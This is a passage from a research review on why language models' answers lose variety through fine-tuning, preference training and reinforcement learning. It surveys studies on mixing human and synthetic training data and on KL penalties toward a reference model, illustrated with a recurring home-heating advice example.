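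A pass-or-fail test also gives every correct program the same reward, which creates the exact ties that Ferbach and colleagues' theory requires. In principle, selection then preserves the proportions of different correct methods. Training may still reduce this variety, because nothing in the reward restores a method that has become rare. When Zhou and colleagues took training with true answers and added their reward for unusual reasoning and their two other changes, the chance of solving an AIME 2024 problem within 16 attempts rose by 12.7 percentage points.

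Even with a perfect verifier, selection can't recover a method that never appears among the model's samples, because it only reweights what the model writes. A few human solutions might supply such a method. Sheen and Zhou show in linear regression that stricter filtering sometimes increases the error, even though the verifier measures every error exactly. A tight threshold leaves fewer examples and can favour questions that the model already handles well.

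For open-ended tasks, the score mostly reflects the judge's preferences. That may be valuable if users share them, and a good judge will certainly remove the claim that open windows save gas. But no test shows that insulation is the right answer to the heating question and that curtains are a wrong one.

Selection can eliminate advice about curtains even if the judge is right that insulation is the best single recommendation for the average household. A developer can avoid this by choosing the best answers within each approach, much as Yi and colleagues kept a quota for each digit. The ten digit labels were already known, but the developer would first have to find out which approaches to heating advice exist. One way is to look through a set of mediocre human answers.

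## Why do answers become alike after a single round of fine-tuning?

A model's answers can also become alike within one training run, before anyone has trained another model on its output. Human demonstrations might prevent this if the example answers cause it, but they may do little if it comes from the base model or from later training on preferences.

### Narrow and broad sets of model answers

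Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured variety in 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model. Apart from the base model itself, the versions belong to three lines of training:

- The Think models learned from about 2.3 million answers with step-by-step reasoning, all written by two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1.
- The Instruct models learned from about 2.2 million answers without the reasoning. These came from a broader set of sources, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1.
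- The six RL-Zero models skipped fine-tuning and went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

After fine-tuning, the Think and Instruct models went through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on preference pairs without a separate reward model, and then reinforcement learning. For each prompt in 15 tasks, the researchers drew 16 answers, removed any reasoning, and measured the average embedding distance between the answers. The table gives that distance as a percentage of the base model's.

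| Line | After fine-tuning | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Instruct | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | 93% |

Fine-tuning the Think model on the two teachers' answers left it with 38% of the base model's variety. Instruct fine-tuning started from that model, and its broader data raised variety to 62% of the base level. The narrow training had apparently made many answers improbable without eliminating them.

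This test does not isolate the effect of breadth, because retraining a narrowed model may restore some variety whatever the data, and the two datasets also covered different kinds of task. Reasoning before answering does not seem to be why the answers became alike. When the researchers made the Think models answer without reasoning first, accuracy fell on the harder tasks but variety did not recover, apart from small increases in stories and one instruction-following test.

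More importantly, no model in the comparison learned from a set of human answers, so the results can't show whether human answers would have worked better. They do suggest that it matters which models write the training answers. The benefit of broader sources also didn't last, since the Instruct model finished with slightly less variety than the Think model.

Stories showed the conflict between quality and variety most clearly. The base model's 16 stories per prompt counted as 6.9 different ones, compared with about 2.6 for the final Think and Instruct models. This measure is similar to the effective number of answers but is computed from embeddings. Yet a model judge preferred the Think and Instruct models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. The RL-Zero models kept nearly all the variety but won only about half of their comparisons, probably because none of their rewards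 concerned fiction.

The answers lost variety in meaning more than in wording. In the Think models' stories, a measure of word variety rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while embedding distance, which reflects differences in meaning, fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Guo, Shang and colleagues found the reverse over repeated rounds of training, with wording becoming less varied and embedding distance hardly changing.

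### How much of the lost variety was useful?

A base model's answers differ partly because many of them are wrong. To estimate how much this matters, Karouzos and colleagues measured variety again among only the correct answers on six tasks with checkable answers. The share of the fall in variety that remained was 83% on a test of following precise instructions, 57% to 64% on mathematics, and 38% and less than 10% on two programming benchmarks. Removing errors therefore accounts for most of the narrowing in programming but less than half of it in mathematics.

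Variety among correct answers has practical value. On a set of algebra problems, Karouzos and colleagues compared two models that each solved about 49% of the problems in a single attempt. The model with twice as much variety among its correct answers gained 15 percentage points from majority voting, while the other gained 7.

Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* that preference training can increase the variety that users benefit from. They gave models 108 programming tasks that specified the input but left open what the program should compute. Each model wrote 32 programs per task. A program counted as valid if it ran without errors and returned something, and two valid programs counted as different if they gave different outputs on the same tests.

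Models trained with reinforcement learning scored higher on this combined measure than models with supervised fine-tuning alone. For DPO, the difference was not statistically significant. Among valid programs alone, the preference-trained models' output was more repetitive.

An invented example shows how both results can hold. Suppose a fine-tuned model writes 32 programs, and 8 of them run, each doing something different. After preference training, 28 run, but they do only 14 different things. The user now has 14 usable ideas instead of 8, even though half of the working programs are repeats.

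Shypula and colleagues found the same overall advantage in creative writing, but they used a language model to judge both quality and similarity. If that model scored human-like or unusual stories too low, as the judge model in Tutone and colleagues' experiment did, the measured advantage would be larger than the real one.

The right amount of variety also depends on the question. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (Dhingra, 2026) gives the example of someone asking how to manage severe chronic pain. The answers should agree on drug interactions and safe doses but offer a range of treatments.

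### Favourites that the base model already had

Some of the sameness may begin in pretraining. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model on LIMA, a small dataset with mostly human-written answers. They added 30 metaphors to teach the model the format, but none was about the five test topics or used the comparisons they expected to be most common. For four of the five topics, the fine-tuned model still used one comparison clearly more often than any other, such as comparing time to a river.

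The researchers then added one metaphor per topic and trained the model again. When the metaphor used the model's most common comparison, that comparison appeared in 48% to 92% of the new outputs. When it used the sixth most common, that comparison appeared in 1% to 12%. The model did not pick up comparisons with food at all. After training on an example that likened time to a sandwich, it still compared time to a river 48% of the time.

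Fortier and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning amplifies existing preferences but can't introduce new ones. That conclusion is too strong, because in their own results the model learned the sandwich comparison when the example appeared five to seven times.

Favourite answers also appeared without fine-tuning. When the Llama base model completed a sentence about time, its metaphors varied widely. When the prompt began with "Sure! Happy to help.", as an assistant's answer might, 87% of the metaphors compared time to a river.

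A base model may therefore be able to answer in many ways, and fine-tuning selects the assistant's way. Suppose forum posts about heating bills mention thick curtains 10% of the time, and energy companies' advice pages mention them 1% of the time. A model that learns to answer like the advice pages will rarely mention curtains, even though it has lost nothing it learned from the forums. Putting examples in the style of the forum posts in the prompt might make it mention curtains more often again. In Fortier and colleagues' experiments, putting metaphors about nature in the prompt likewise shifted the base model's comparisons towards nature.

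The evidence covers five topics and one fine-tuned model, and it doesn't explain where the favourites come from. In a preliminary analysis, the researchers found that frequency in the pretraining text alone could not predict them. Base models may also have learned assistant habits from model-written text on the web, which Fortier and colleagues suggest as a possible reason why another base model, Qwen3, needed less prompting to converge.

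Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, found that language models favour certain words in stories, and that this is hard to explain by pretraining alone. They asked four models from different developers for 20,000 stories, with prompts no more specific than "Write a story". At least one of 11 words, among them "Elias", "keeper" and "lighthouse", appeared in 88.3% of the stories. They then looked for these words in published novels and in Olmo 3's training data.

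| Occurrences per million words | "Elias" | "lighthouse" |
|---|---|---|
| Contemporary novels | 2.7 | 5.5 |
| Fiction in the pretraining data | 4.0 | 4.6 |
| Fiction in the later training data | 52.7 | 10.1 |
| The models' stories | 2,428 | 3,005 |

Both words are far less common in the training data than in the output. Stories with at least one of the 11 words made up 3.0% of the stories used for supervised fine-tuning, 8.0% of those for DPO and 10.9% of those for reinforcement learning. This suggests that the preference stages make the words more common, but Hamilton and Mimno did not retrain a model without these stories to test this. They speculate that training may favour these stories because so many of the alternatives contain copyrighted characters or adult content.

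Preference training could turn a small lead into a large one, as in the earlier example of raters' bias towards familiar text. If a lighthouse starts with a probability of 2% and 98 other settings start with 1% each, the stronger parameter value from that example raises the lighthouse's probability to about 40%.

### What preference training adds

Preference training also made fiction less varied in the experiment by Li and colleagues, in which a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model continued human stories. Across different *New Yorker* stories, the base model's style varied about six times as much as the human authors' did. This variation fell to 0.84 times the human level after supervised fine-tuning and to 0.49 times after DPO.

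The first step is hard to interpret because the base model received only the opening of the story, while the later versions also received an instruction. It is also not clearly a loss, since the base model had been far more erratic than people. Treating a base model as the ideal counts too much narrowing as harm. The second step is easier to interpret because the format stayed the same, and it took the model well below the human level.

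Continuations of the same opening became more alike too. Their variation in style fell to 83% of the base model's after fine-tuning, then to about 40% in the two later stages. On this measure, most of the narrowing happened after training on the demonstrations had ended.

Fortier and colleagues compared the training stages of four models on 100 open-ended requests. Answers were already very similar after supervised fine-tuning and became only slightly more similar in later stages. The Olmo results above suggest why findings differ on how much each stage contributes. DPO reduced variety by 23 points in the Instruct model but by only 4 in the Think model, because the Think model had much less variety left after fine-tuning.

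### Similarity between models

Models from different companies can also give similar answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended requests from each of more than 70 models. In 79% of cases, the average embedding similarity among one model's answers to a request was above 0.8, where 1 is the maximum. The average similarity between different models' answers was 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models produced the same nine-word motto for a self-help page.

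In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that answers to one prompt share a topic and a format, so they will look similar even if their ideas differ. They paired answers that expressed different ideas, using 43 of the models from the original study. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains, but much less than the raw scores suggest.

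The original study also described the models' metaphors for time as two clusters, rivers and weavers. When Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label the original answers, 90% used a river, only 3% used weaving, and the rest used many rarer comparisons. The river is a very old metaphor for time, so the models may partly be reflecting human habits. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers for comparison, but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

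*Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026) compares model-written stories with human ones. It reports that larger models with more post-training wrote stories more like individual human stories, but their stories lacked the diversity found across human stories.

Answers from the same model can become more alike while answers from different models become less alike. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared models from five families released between 2024 and 2026, using 25 measures of content and form. Among the measures that changed significantly, similarity within a model rose on 17 of 22, and similarity between models fell on 14 of 21.

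Between different models, embedding distance fell by 10%, which suggests their answers became more alike, but a measure that matches individual sentences rose by 9.6%, which suggests the opposite. The sentence measure also agreed better with people's judgements of whether two answers meant the same thing. Claims that all models are converging therefore depend heavily on the choice of measure.

Qiu and colleagues also followed two training pipelines, Olmo 3 and Tülu 3. The embedding distance between the two models' answers was 0.252 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.172 after DPO and 0.164 after reinforcement learning. Here the finer measures of meaning also showed the answers converging. But the Allen Institute for AI developed both pipelines, so similar preference data may have made the models' answers more alike.

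### What human demonstrations could change

Human demonstrations are most likely to help when one or two models wrote all the fine-tuning answers. Answers from many people should cover more approaches, unless those people all follow the same style guide. A varied group of models might provide some of the same benefit, but the Olmo experiment can't show whether human answers or a mix of models would work better.

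Demonstrations could also make a model more likely to use ideas that it already rates as plausible, such as thick curtains. But a single example of a less favoured idea had little effect in Fortier and colleagues' experiment. A few thousand human answers spread across every topic may therefore have little effect on any one of them, while several answers to similar questions could have more.

Preference optimisation comes after training on demonstrations and still pushes answers to become alike. It removed most of the Instruct model's lead over the Think model. To keep what human answers add, a developer would probably also have to change the preference pairs, the reward or the penalty for moving away from the reference model.

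A small set of demonstrations also cannot undo the similarities models acquire from pretraining on much the same web text. If several developers add the same public collection of human answers, each model may become more varied while the models still resemble one another. Using different collections would be more likely to make the models differ.

For a direct test, researchers could fine-tune one copy of a base model on human answers and another on several models' answers to the same prompts, then give both copies the same preference training. They would need to compare the variety among good answers after that training, since an advantage measured right after fine-tuning might not last.

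## What happens when human and model answers are mixed in training?

Researchers have already run part of the experiment just described. Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, trained copies of one model on human and model answers to the same prompts, but stopped after supervised fine-tuning. Others have mixed human and model text in measured proportions, but most recorded accuracy or average loss, not variety.

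### The same prompts answered by people and by models

Schaffelder and Gatt began with Dolly, a set of human answers to about 15,000 prompts ranging from factual questions to creative writing. They had language models answer the same prompts. One Llama 3.1 model answered all of them in the single-source versions, while four models from different developers each answered a quarter in the multi-source versions. The researchers fine-tuned the assistant versions of Llama 3.1, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, on either the human answers or one of the model-written sets, but never on a mix of human and model answers.

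The human answers were much shorter than the models' (79 tokens on average, compared with 243) and used a larger vocabulary. The fitted curves imply about 64,000 distinct words in a million tokens of human answers, compared with 42,000 to 48,000 for each of the twelve models. Embedding distance was only slightly higher for the human answers (0.97 compared with 0.95).

The table shows the effects on the 8-billion-parameter model. The first measure is the perplexity of the fine-tuned model's answers under the original Llama (standard deviation in brackets). It is higher when the answers are less like the original's. The second is the perplexity of held-out human answers under the fine-tuned model, where lower is better. Quality runs from 1 to 5, and self-preference is zero when a judge favours its own summaries no more than other models'.

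| Training answers | Perplexity of its answers | Perplexity of human answers | Quality | Self-preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.30 (0.17) | 8.33 | 4.95 | 0.26 |
| One model | 1.26 (0.13) | 11.04 | 4.92 | 0.19 |
| Four models | 1.38 (0.20) | 6.88 | 4.93 | 0.16 |
| People | 2.68 (1.43) | 4.34 | 2.79 | −0.01 |

Training on one model's answers narrowed the range of outputs. Training on human answers widened it far more than training on four models' answers did. Some of that extra spread is probably noise. In one reply, for example, the model trained on human answers listed 52 nearly identical suggestions.

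The quality scores come only from replies to harmful requests, where a well-written refusal could earn full marks, so they are little evidence of the quality of ordinary answers. The judge was also the 70-billion-parameter Llama, which almost never chose a human summary over a model's in a separate test, so it may have given human answers lower scores for their style as well as for real faults. Fine-tuning on any of these sources can also weaken a model's refusals.

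The small model's self-preference may have fallen only because the model started choosing at random. Before training, it chose human news summaries about 5% of the time. After training on human answers, it chose them 51% of the time, but it also chose each of the four models' summaries 49% to 51% of the time, as a random judge would. The large model still had clear preferences after training on human answers, and its self-preference fell from 0.24 to 0.06, so its bias seems to have shrunk.

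Training on human answers raised word variety across the large model's answers from 58.4 to 61.5 out of 100, but training on a mixture of answers from four very large models raised it about as much, to 61.7. In the small model, training on human answers lowered word variety from 55.1 to 52.1. These figures don't compare several answers to the same prompt, so they can't show whether the models suggested more approaches.

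### A few human examples among thousands

Ashok and May (2024), in *A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way*, replaced human training examples with synthetic ones step by step while keeping the total number fixed. They used eight datasets in which a model has to check a claim or answer a question using a supplied text. They prompted GPT-3.5 with a few human examples to write the synthetic ones, then fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on each mixture.

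On almost every dataset, performance fell only slightly until 90% of the examples were synthetic, then dropped sharply. Ashok and May examined this range more closely, using 5,000 examples in total (500 for the smallest dataset). Replacing 125 synthetic examples with human ones reliably improved the results.

They also estimated how many more synthetic examples would have the same effect as 200 additional human ones. They fitted a curve in which the score rises by a constant amount each time the synthetic set doubles. Suppose each doubling adds one point, and 200 human examples add three points to a model trained on 2,000 synthetic examples. Matching that gain takes three doublings, or 14,000 more synthetic examples. If the human examples had added four points, it would take 30,000 more, so a small error in the score greatly changes the estimate.

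The median estimates ranged from 237 synthetic examples on one fact-checking dataset to 36,901 on a set of questions about fairy tales. Ashok and May advise against taking the numbers literally.

The experiments measured accuracy and word overlap with reference answers, not the variety of the models' output. Variety in the training data doesn't explain the benefit of human examples well. In one dataset, 14.9% of the human claims were duplicates, compared with 0.3% of the synthetic ones. The synthetic examples did copy more wording from the supplied texts, which people more often rephrased.

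People had also written all the test questions, so a few human examples may have helped only by showing the model what such questions look like. The researchers partly addressed this by training on some fact-checking datasets and testing on others, and more synthetic data still lowered accuracy.

Human examples had a smaller advantage in later comparisons, though none of these repeated the test with 125 examples. *Better as Generators Than Classifiers* (2026) reports similar results from human and synthetic data on classification tasks across many languages, up to about 100 examples. Beyond that, synthetic data helped less, and with 400 examples the advantage of human data reached 10% for languages with less available text and 5% for the others.

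*AirQA* (2025) found that 400 human-made examples of questions about research papers were about as useful as 1,000 generated ones. The human set took about 133 hours to make, at 20 minutes per example, while the generated set took less than six hours, at 20 seconds per example. In *RadAnnotate* (2026), adding 30% synthetic data to human-labelled radiology reports slightly reduced performance on three of the four kinds of term that the model had to label.

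Making synthetic data more varied does not by itself make it as useful as human data. Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in LLM-generated Data*, produced synthetic training sets at seven levels of word variety for question answering and story completion. Models trained on more varied sets generally had lower loss on human test examples, but models trained on the same amount of human data always did better. For the stories, the most varied synthetic set was further from the human data than the least varied one (a KL divergence of 3.02 compared with 2.45). Mixing moderately varied synthetic data with human data helped when human examples were scarce.

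### Mixtures on a fixed budget

Human examples cost far more than synthetic ones, so equal numbers may be the wrong comparison for a developer. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) compared human and synthetic preference data at equal cost. They estimated that a human-labelled pair costs $1.30 and a synthetic pair costs one or two cents. With $100, a developer could buy 76 human pairs or nearly 10,000 synthetic pairs about helpfulness.

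The researchers fine-tuned three base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on the preferred answers, then used DPO on the pairs. A language model judged how often the tuned models' answers beat reference answers. Synthetic data matched or beat human data at every budget where the researchers tried both. Human data never overtook the best synthetic result for summaries. It did for helpfulness in two of the three models, but only with 10,000 pairs, which cost $13,000.

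Banerjee and colleagues then divided $13,000 between the two sources, spending 95% to 99% on human pairs. Synthetic pairs are so cheap that human pairs still made up 13% to 44% of the helpfulness data and 22% to 60% of the summary data. On average, the mixtures almost never beat the better of the two sources used alone. For summaries, the Llama model won 52% to 56% of its comparisons after training on mixtures, 59% after training on human data alone and 72% after the best synthetic run.

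Those mixtures contained at least 9,500 human pairs, almost as many as the purely human set. So adding thousands of synthetic pairs made the Llama model's summaries worse, even though synthetic pairs alone worked well. The researchers suggest that mixing dilutes the better source. The two kinds of pair may also have rewarded different styles. Each result averages only two runs, and the synthetic-only figure is the best of several budgets, which slightly favours it.

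Training on a small set of human examples could make a model worse. The Qwen model won 41% of its summary comparisons before training, 20% after training on 230 human pairs and 42% after training on 6,000. This is consistent with Ashok and May's results, because they added their few human examples to thousands of synthetic ones.

In most of these datasets, people had only chosen between answers, many of which models had written. The exception was a set of Reddit comments ranked by votes. All three models scored lower after training on it than before, even when the topics were restricted and the comments filtered by score. Votes can reward a joke or an early post as well as good advice. Forum comments also don't read like an assistant's answers, so the judge may have penalised their style as well as weak content. The study did not measure whether the comments made the models' output more varied.

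### Training on teachers' problems and comments

Tan, Nam and colleagues (2026) measured both variety and acceptability in *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching*. Their human data were 1,477 mathematics problems from a school curriculum and 3,021 comments by 61 teachers on pupils' essays. They trained two small assistant models on about half of the curriculum units and writing assignments, and tested them on the rest.

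One version of each model was trained directly on the human examples. The other was trained with DPO, with the human answer always preferred to a model's, as in SPIN. For the essay comments, the DPO loss dropped sharply almost immediately because style alone distinguished the human answers from the model answers.

The table shows the average embedding similarity between outputs (lower means more varied) and the percentage of outputs that passed one of the quality checks.

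| Source | Problems: similarity | Problems: solvable | Comments: similarity | Comments: accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.35 | 98% | 0.25 | 89% |
| Llama, prompted | 0.53 | 93% | 0.37 | 88% |
| Llama, fine-tuned | 0.43 | 95% | 0.29 | 75% |
| Llama, DPO | 0.46 | 76% | 0.34 | 82% |
| Qwen, prompted | 0.74 | 98% | 0.31 | 82% |
| Qwen, fine-tuned | 0.57 | 98% | 0.25 | 75% |
| Qwen, DPO | 0.53 | 96% | 0.30 | 81% |

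Both kinds of training increased variety on this measure. Fine-tuning did not make the mathematics problems less solvable, but it did make the essay comments less accurate. The researchers measured variety only among acceptable outputs, so the gains do not come from nonsense.

Some of the gains were superficial, however. Tan and colleagues repeated the measurement after hiding names, numbers, suggested wording and quotations from the essays. The fine-tuned Llama model's comments then had a similarity of 0.39, barely below the prompted model's 0.41. The fine-tuned Qwen model's comments were still clearly less similar than those of its prompted counterpart, at 0.28 compared with 0.39.

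Training on the human problems also did little to widen the range of tasks. About 49% of the human problems required pupils to calculate something, compared with 81% of the problems from prompted models. After training, 96% of the models' problems still involved calculating or constructing something, such as a graph. The other 4% were spread across seven kinds of task, including finding the mistake in a worked solution. Light training may partly explain this, since the learning rate for mathematics was a twentieth of the one used to fine-tune on comments.

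In the essay comments, fine-tuning exaggerated some of the teachers' habits. Questions appeared in 27% of the teachers' training comments and 41.5% of the fine-tuned models' comments. Criticism rose from 19% to 29%, and praise from 22% to 27%. The models also repeated three-word phrases three to four times as often as the teachers did. A stock question such as "Why is this relevant?" could pass the quality checks even when it didn't help the pupil.

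The teachers' examples showed the models what teachers wrote, but little about when each kind of comment was appropriate. Similarly, if many human answers about heating ask whether the reader rents or owns their home, a model might learn to ask this every time without learning to use the reply.

### Natural and rephrased text in pretraining

Results for mixtures are more favourable in pretraining. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* reports experiments on more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters, trained on up to 200 billion tokens. The natural text came from an unfiltered web crawl. A 7-billion-parameter model rewrote some of these pages in the style of a good encyclopedia or as questions and answers, and wrote new textbook chapters.

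Models trained on one-third rephrased and two-thirds natural text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on natural text alone, at least with large amounts of data. Training on rephrased text alone was no faster than training on natural text alone. This is some of the best evidence for keeping rough human text, because the tidier rephrased text worked best when added to the original. But rephrased text still carries the content of the human text, so the result can't be applied directly to answers that a model writes from scratch.

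To find the best proportions, the researchers trained about 400 of the models on ten mixtures, ranging from 0% to 100% synthetic data. These models had 200 million to 1 billion parameters.

| Synthetic text | Best share found |
|---|---|
| Encyclopedia-style rewriting | About 30% at all scales |
| Questions and answers | About 50% at small scales, falling towards 30% |
| New textbook chapters | Often under 5% at small scales, rising with scale |

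The 30% figure is approximate because this search included no mixture between 20% and 50%. The best share also depends on data and model size. In the main experiments, a mixture with 67% rephrased text did slightly better than one with 33% as the amount of data grew, but slightly worse as the models grew.

Pages rephrased by an 8-billion-parameter model made better training text than those rephrased by a 3-billion-parameter model, but a 70-billion-parameter model brought no further improvement and did worse on the encyclopedia style.

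Word coverage did not explain the results either. The web pages used a slightly wider range of words than the synthetic text, and their word frequencies were closest to those of the test text, but training on web pages alone did not give the lowest loss. The experiments cover a single generation and measure average loss, so the models' knowledge of rare facts could still have suffered.

In *How to Synthesize Text Data without Model Collapse?*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2024) found that a model performed worse each time the synthetic share of its training data increased. They trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model on 50 billion tokens, using five mixtures that ranged from all human to all synthetic text. The synthetic text came from Cosmopedia, a collection of model-written textbooks, blog posts and stories. Average perplexity over 22 kinds of test text, where lower is better, was 21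 with only human text, then 22, 24 and 27 for the mixtures in between, and 49 with only synthetic text.

Most of the damage therefore came in the last step, when the remaining human text was removed, much as in Ashok and May's experiments. The effect varied widely by type of text. Perplexity rose from 11 to 17 on mathematics, but from 31 to 130 on European Parliament proceedings, which include many languages. On a few types, such as scientific papers, perplexity improved slightly with the smallest share of synthetic text.

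The two pretraining studies conflict less than they seem to. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues used Cosmopedia, which resembles the newly written textbooks that also did poorly at small scales in the larger study. They did not test rephrased web pages in this experiment.

Human documents had perplexities from about 1 to more than 100 under Llama 3, while nearly all the synthetic ones were below 14, so the synthetic data lacked most of the high-perplexity tail of human text. Choosing the synthetic documents whose word patterns most resembled human text barely improved the trained model.

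### Editing single tokens of human text

As a compromise, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues propose keeping human text and letting a model change individual tokens in it. Llama 3 first computes the probability of each token given the ones before it. The rule is then

- if the probability is below 0.99, keep the human token
- otherwise, draw a new token from the model's probabilities

In the sentence "hang thick curtains in front of the window", a model might give "of" a probability of 99.5% after "in front". The method would resample that word and get "of" 199 times out of 200. It would keep "curtains" because that word is much harder to predict.

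If the draws follow the model's probabilities, at most 1% of the eligible tokens change on average, so the edited text remains almost entirely human. This makes editing a cautious way to use synthetic data, but it requires as much human text as before.

Zhu, Cheng and colleagues prove, again for linear regression, that the error after repeated editing stays below twice the first model's error. This bound depends on limiting the edits over the rounds. Changing every example in every round would amount to ordinary replacement, which has no such bound.

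The researchers tested the method by continuing to pretrain existing models on specialised text, with and without editing. The table gives average benchmark scores.

| Model and subject | Original text | Edited text |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B, biomedicine | 38.8 | 40.9 |
| OLMo-1B, finance | 47.9 | 50.2 |
| OLMo-1B, mathematics | 16.3 | 16.6 |
| Llama 3 8B, biomedicine | 56.0 | 56.5 |
| Llama 3 8B, finance | 71.4 | 72.2 |

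The average scores improved in every case, although scores on some individual tests fell. Llama 3's accuracy on one set of biomedical questions dropped from 69.1% to 65.3%. These scores do not measure whether the models' answers became more or less varied.

The method has a drawback for weak human demonstrations because it leaves surprising words alone, and mistakes are often surprising. The editing would keep both the advice about thick curtains and the false claim that opening the windows in winter saves gas. A developer who wants to correct the content of human answers would need a different kind of editing that includes fact-checking.

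### Were the human answers weaker?

None of these studies varied the proportions of human answers and higher-scoring model answers to the same prompts. Tan and colleagues came closest. Their checks accepted 89% of the teachers' comments as accurate and all of those by GPT-5.2, a much stronger model than the ones they trained. But the teachers' comments were at least as accurate as those the two small models wrote before training. The checks also sometimes underrated people, for example by rejecting personal praise and review problems that belonged to the curriculum.

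The Reddit comments in Banerjee and colleagues' experiments and the unfiltered web pages may well have been worse than a good model's text, but the researchers did not compare their quality. Schaffelder and Gatt did not score the quality of the Dolly answers either. The results therefore support keeping some human text in several settings, but they do not show what happens when that text is known to be weaker.

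| Study | Human or natural share | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schaffelder and Gatt | 0% or 100% | How the source of the answers changes a model's wording and judgements | The effect of mixing, or the quality of ordinary answers |
| Ashok and May | 0% to 100%, including 2.5% and 5% | The value of a few human examples for accuracy | Whether answers become more varied |
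| Zhu, Lin and colleagues | 0%, 100% and mixtures | How variety in synthetic training data affects loss on human text | Whether the trained models' answers are more varied |
| Banerjee and colleagues | 0%, 13% to 60%, and 100% of preference pairs | Which source wins more comparisons for the same money | The effect on variety, or of human-written answers in most datasets |
| Tan and colleagues | 100% in fine-tuning; human answer always preferred in DPO | Changes in variety and acceptability in two teaching tasks | Whether adding model answers would prevent the loss of accuracy |
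| *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* | 0% to 100% | The mixtures with the lowest loss after one generation | The fate of rare facts, or the effect of repeated training |
| Zhu, Cheng and colleagues | 0% to 100% in five steps, plus edited human text | The harm from one kind of synthetic text, and small gains from editing | The effect on the variety of answers, or on errors in human demonstrations |

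## Can a penalty for drifting from a human reference do the same work?

When a developer mixes human answers into the training set, the model also learns the mistakes in those answers. The second compromise uses the human answers only to train the reference model. A penalty then limits how far the new model drifts from that reference while reinforcement learning raises its score.

### How the penalty changes the answers

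The usual objective is still the average reward minus β · D(model‖ref), where β is the weight of the penalty. The best possible model matches the target distribution

target(y) = ref(y) · exp(reward(y) / β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Lambert shows this by rewriting the objective as

β · log Z − β · D(model‖target)

The first part is the same for every model, and the second is highest when the model matches the target exactly. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats the reference as a prior belief about what to write and the reward as evidence that updates it.

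In the earlier selection example, 70% of human answers recommended insulation, 25% the thermostat and 5% thick curtains, and the judge gave them weights of 2, 1 and 1. Each weight is exp(reward), so the penalty raises it to the power 1/β. With β = 0.25, the multiplier for insulation is 2⁴ = 16, and the share for curtains falls to 0.05 / (0.70 · 16 + 0.25 + 0.05), or about 0.4%.

| β | Insulation | Thermostat | Curtains |
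|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 70% | 25% | 5% |
| 4 | 73.5% | 22.1% | 4.4% |
| 1 | 82.4% | 14.7% | 2.9% |
| 0.25 | 97.4% | 2.2% | 0.4% |
| 0.1 | 99.96% | 0.03% | 0.007% |

A penalty with a β of about 0.35 gives the same shares as adding 10% human answers in every round of the selection loop, with curtains at 0.9%. But only adding human answers keeps the share of curtains from falling toward zero as the judge's preferences get stronger. If the weight for insulation were 10, the loop with human answers would still settle at about 0.6% curtains, while the penalty would leave about 0.01%.

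The penalty cannot bring back an answer that the reference never gives, because any multiple of zero is zero. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) defends the penalty by proving that if the reference gives every answer some probability, so does the best penalised model, and concludes that the model cannot collapse. The proof is correct, but it allows probabilities too small to matter, such as the 0.007% for curtains in the table.

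GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) point out in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that answers with equal rewards keep their reference proportions. If the judge rewarded curtains and insulation equally, insulation would remain 14 times as common at every β. Curtains wouldn't become any rarer relative to insulation, but a developer also couldn't make them relatively more common by weakening the penalty.

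### What the reference protects

The reference is usually the model after supervised fine-tuning, although Lambert notes that it can also be a checkpoint from earlier reinforcement learning. If the fine-tuning answers came from other models, the penalty preserves those models' tendencies. If fine-tuning on those answers has reduced curtains from 5% to 0.1%, even an infinitely strong penalty would only keep them at 0.1%.

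Similarly, a penalty for drifting from the fine-tuned Olmo 3 Think model would not restore the 62% of the base model's variety that the fine-tuned model had already lost. To preserve human variety with a penalty, a developer needs a reference model trained on human answers, or the base model itself, which does not reliably answer questions.

*KL-Regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) shows that, with the usual penalty for distance from several references at once, the combined reference supports only answers that every reference supports, because it multiplies their probabilities instead of averaging them. If a human reference gives curtains a 5% probability and an assistant reference gives them 0.01%, equal weights produce a combined share of only about 0.2%. A human reference therefore can't fully make up for an assistant reference that has almost lost an answer.

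### The two directions of the divergence

The penalty D(model‖ref) is often called the reverse KL divergence, and D(ref‖model) the forward KL divergence. Training estimates the reverse KL from answers the model generates, subtracting each answer's log-probability under the reference from its log-probability under the model, so answers the model no longer writes are left out of the calculation.

In the heating example, dropping curtains entirely and rescaling the other answers gives a reverse KL divergence of log(1/0.95), or 0.05. Moving all the probability to insulation gives log(1/0.70), or 0.36. With β = 0.1, the penalty for moving everything to insulation is only 0.036, while the average reward rises by about 0.21.

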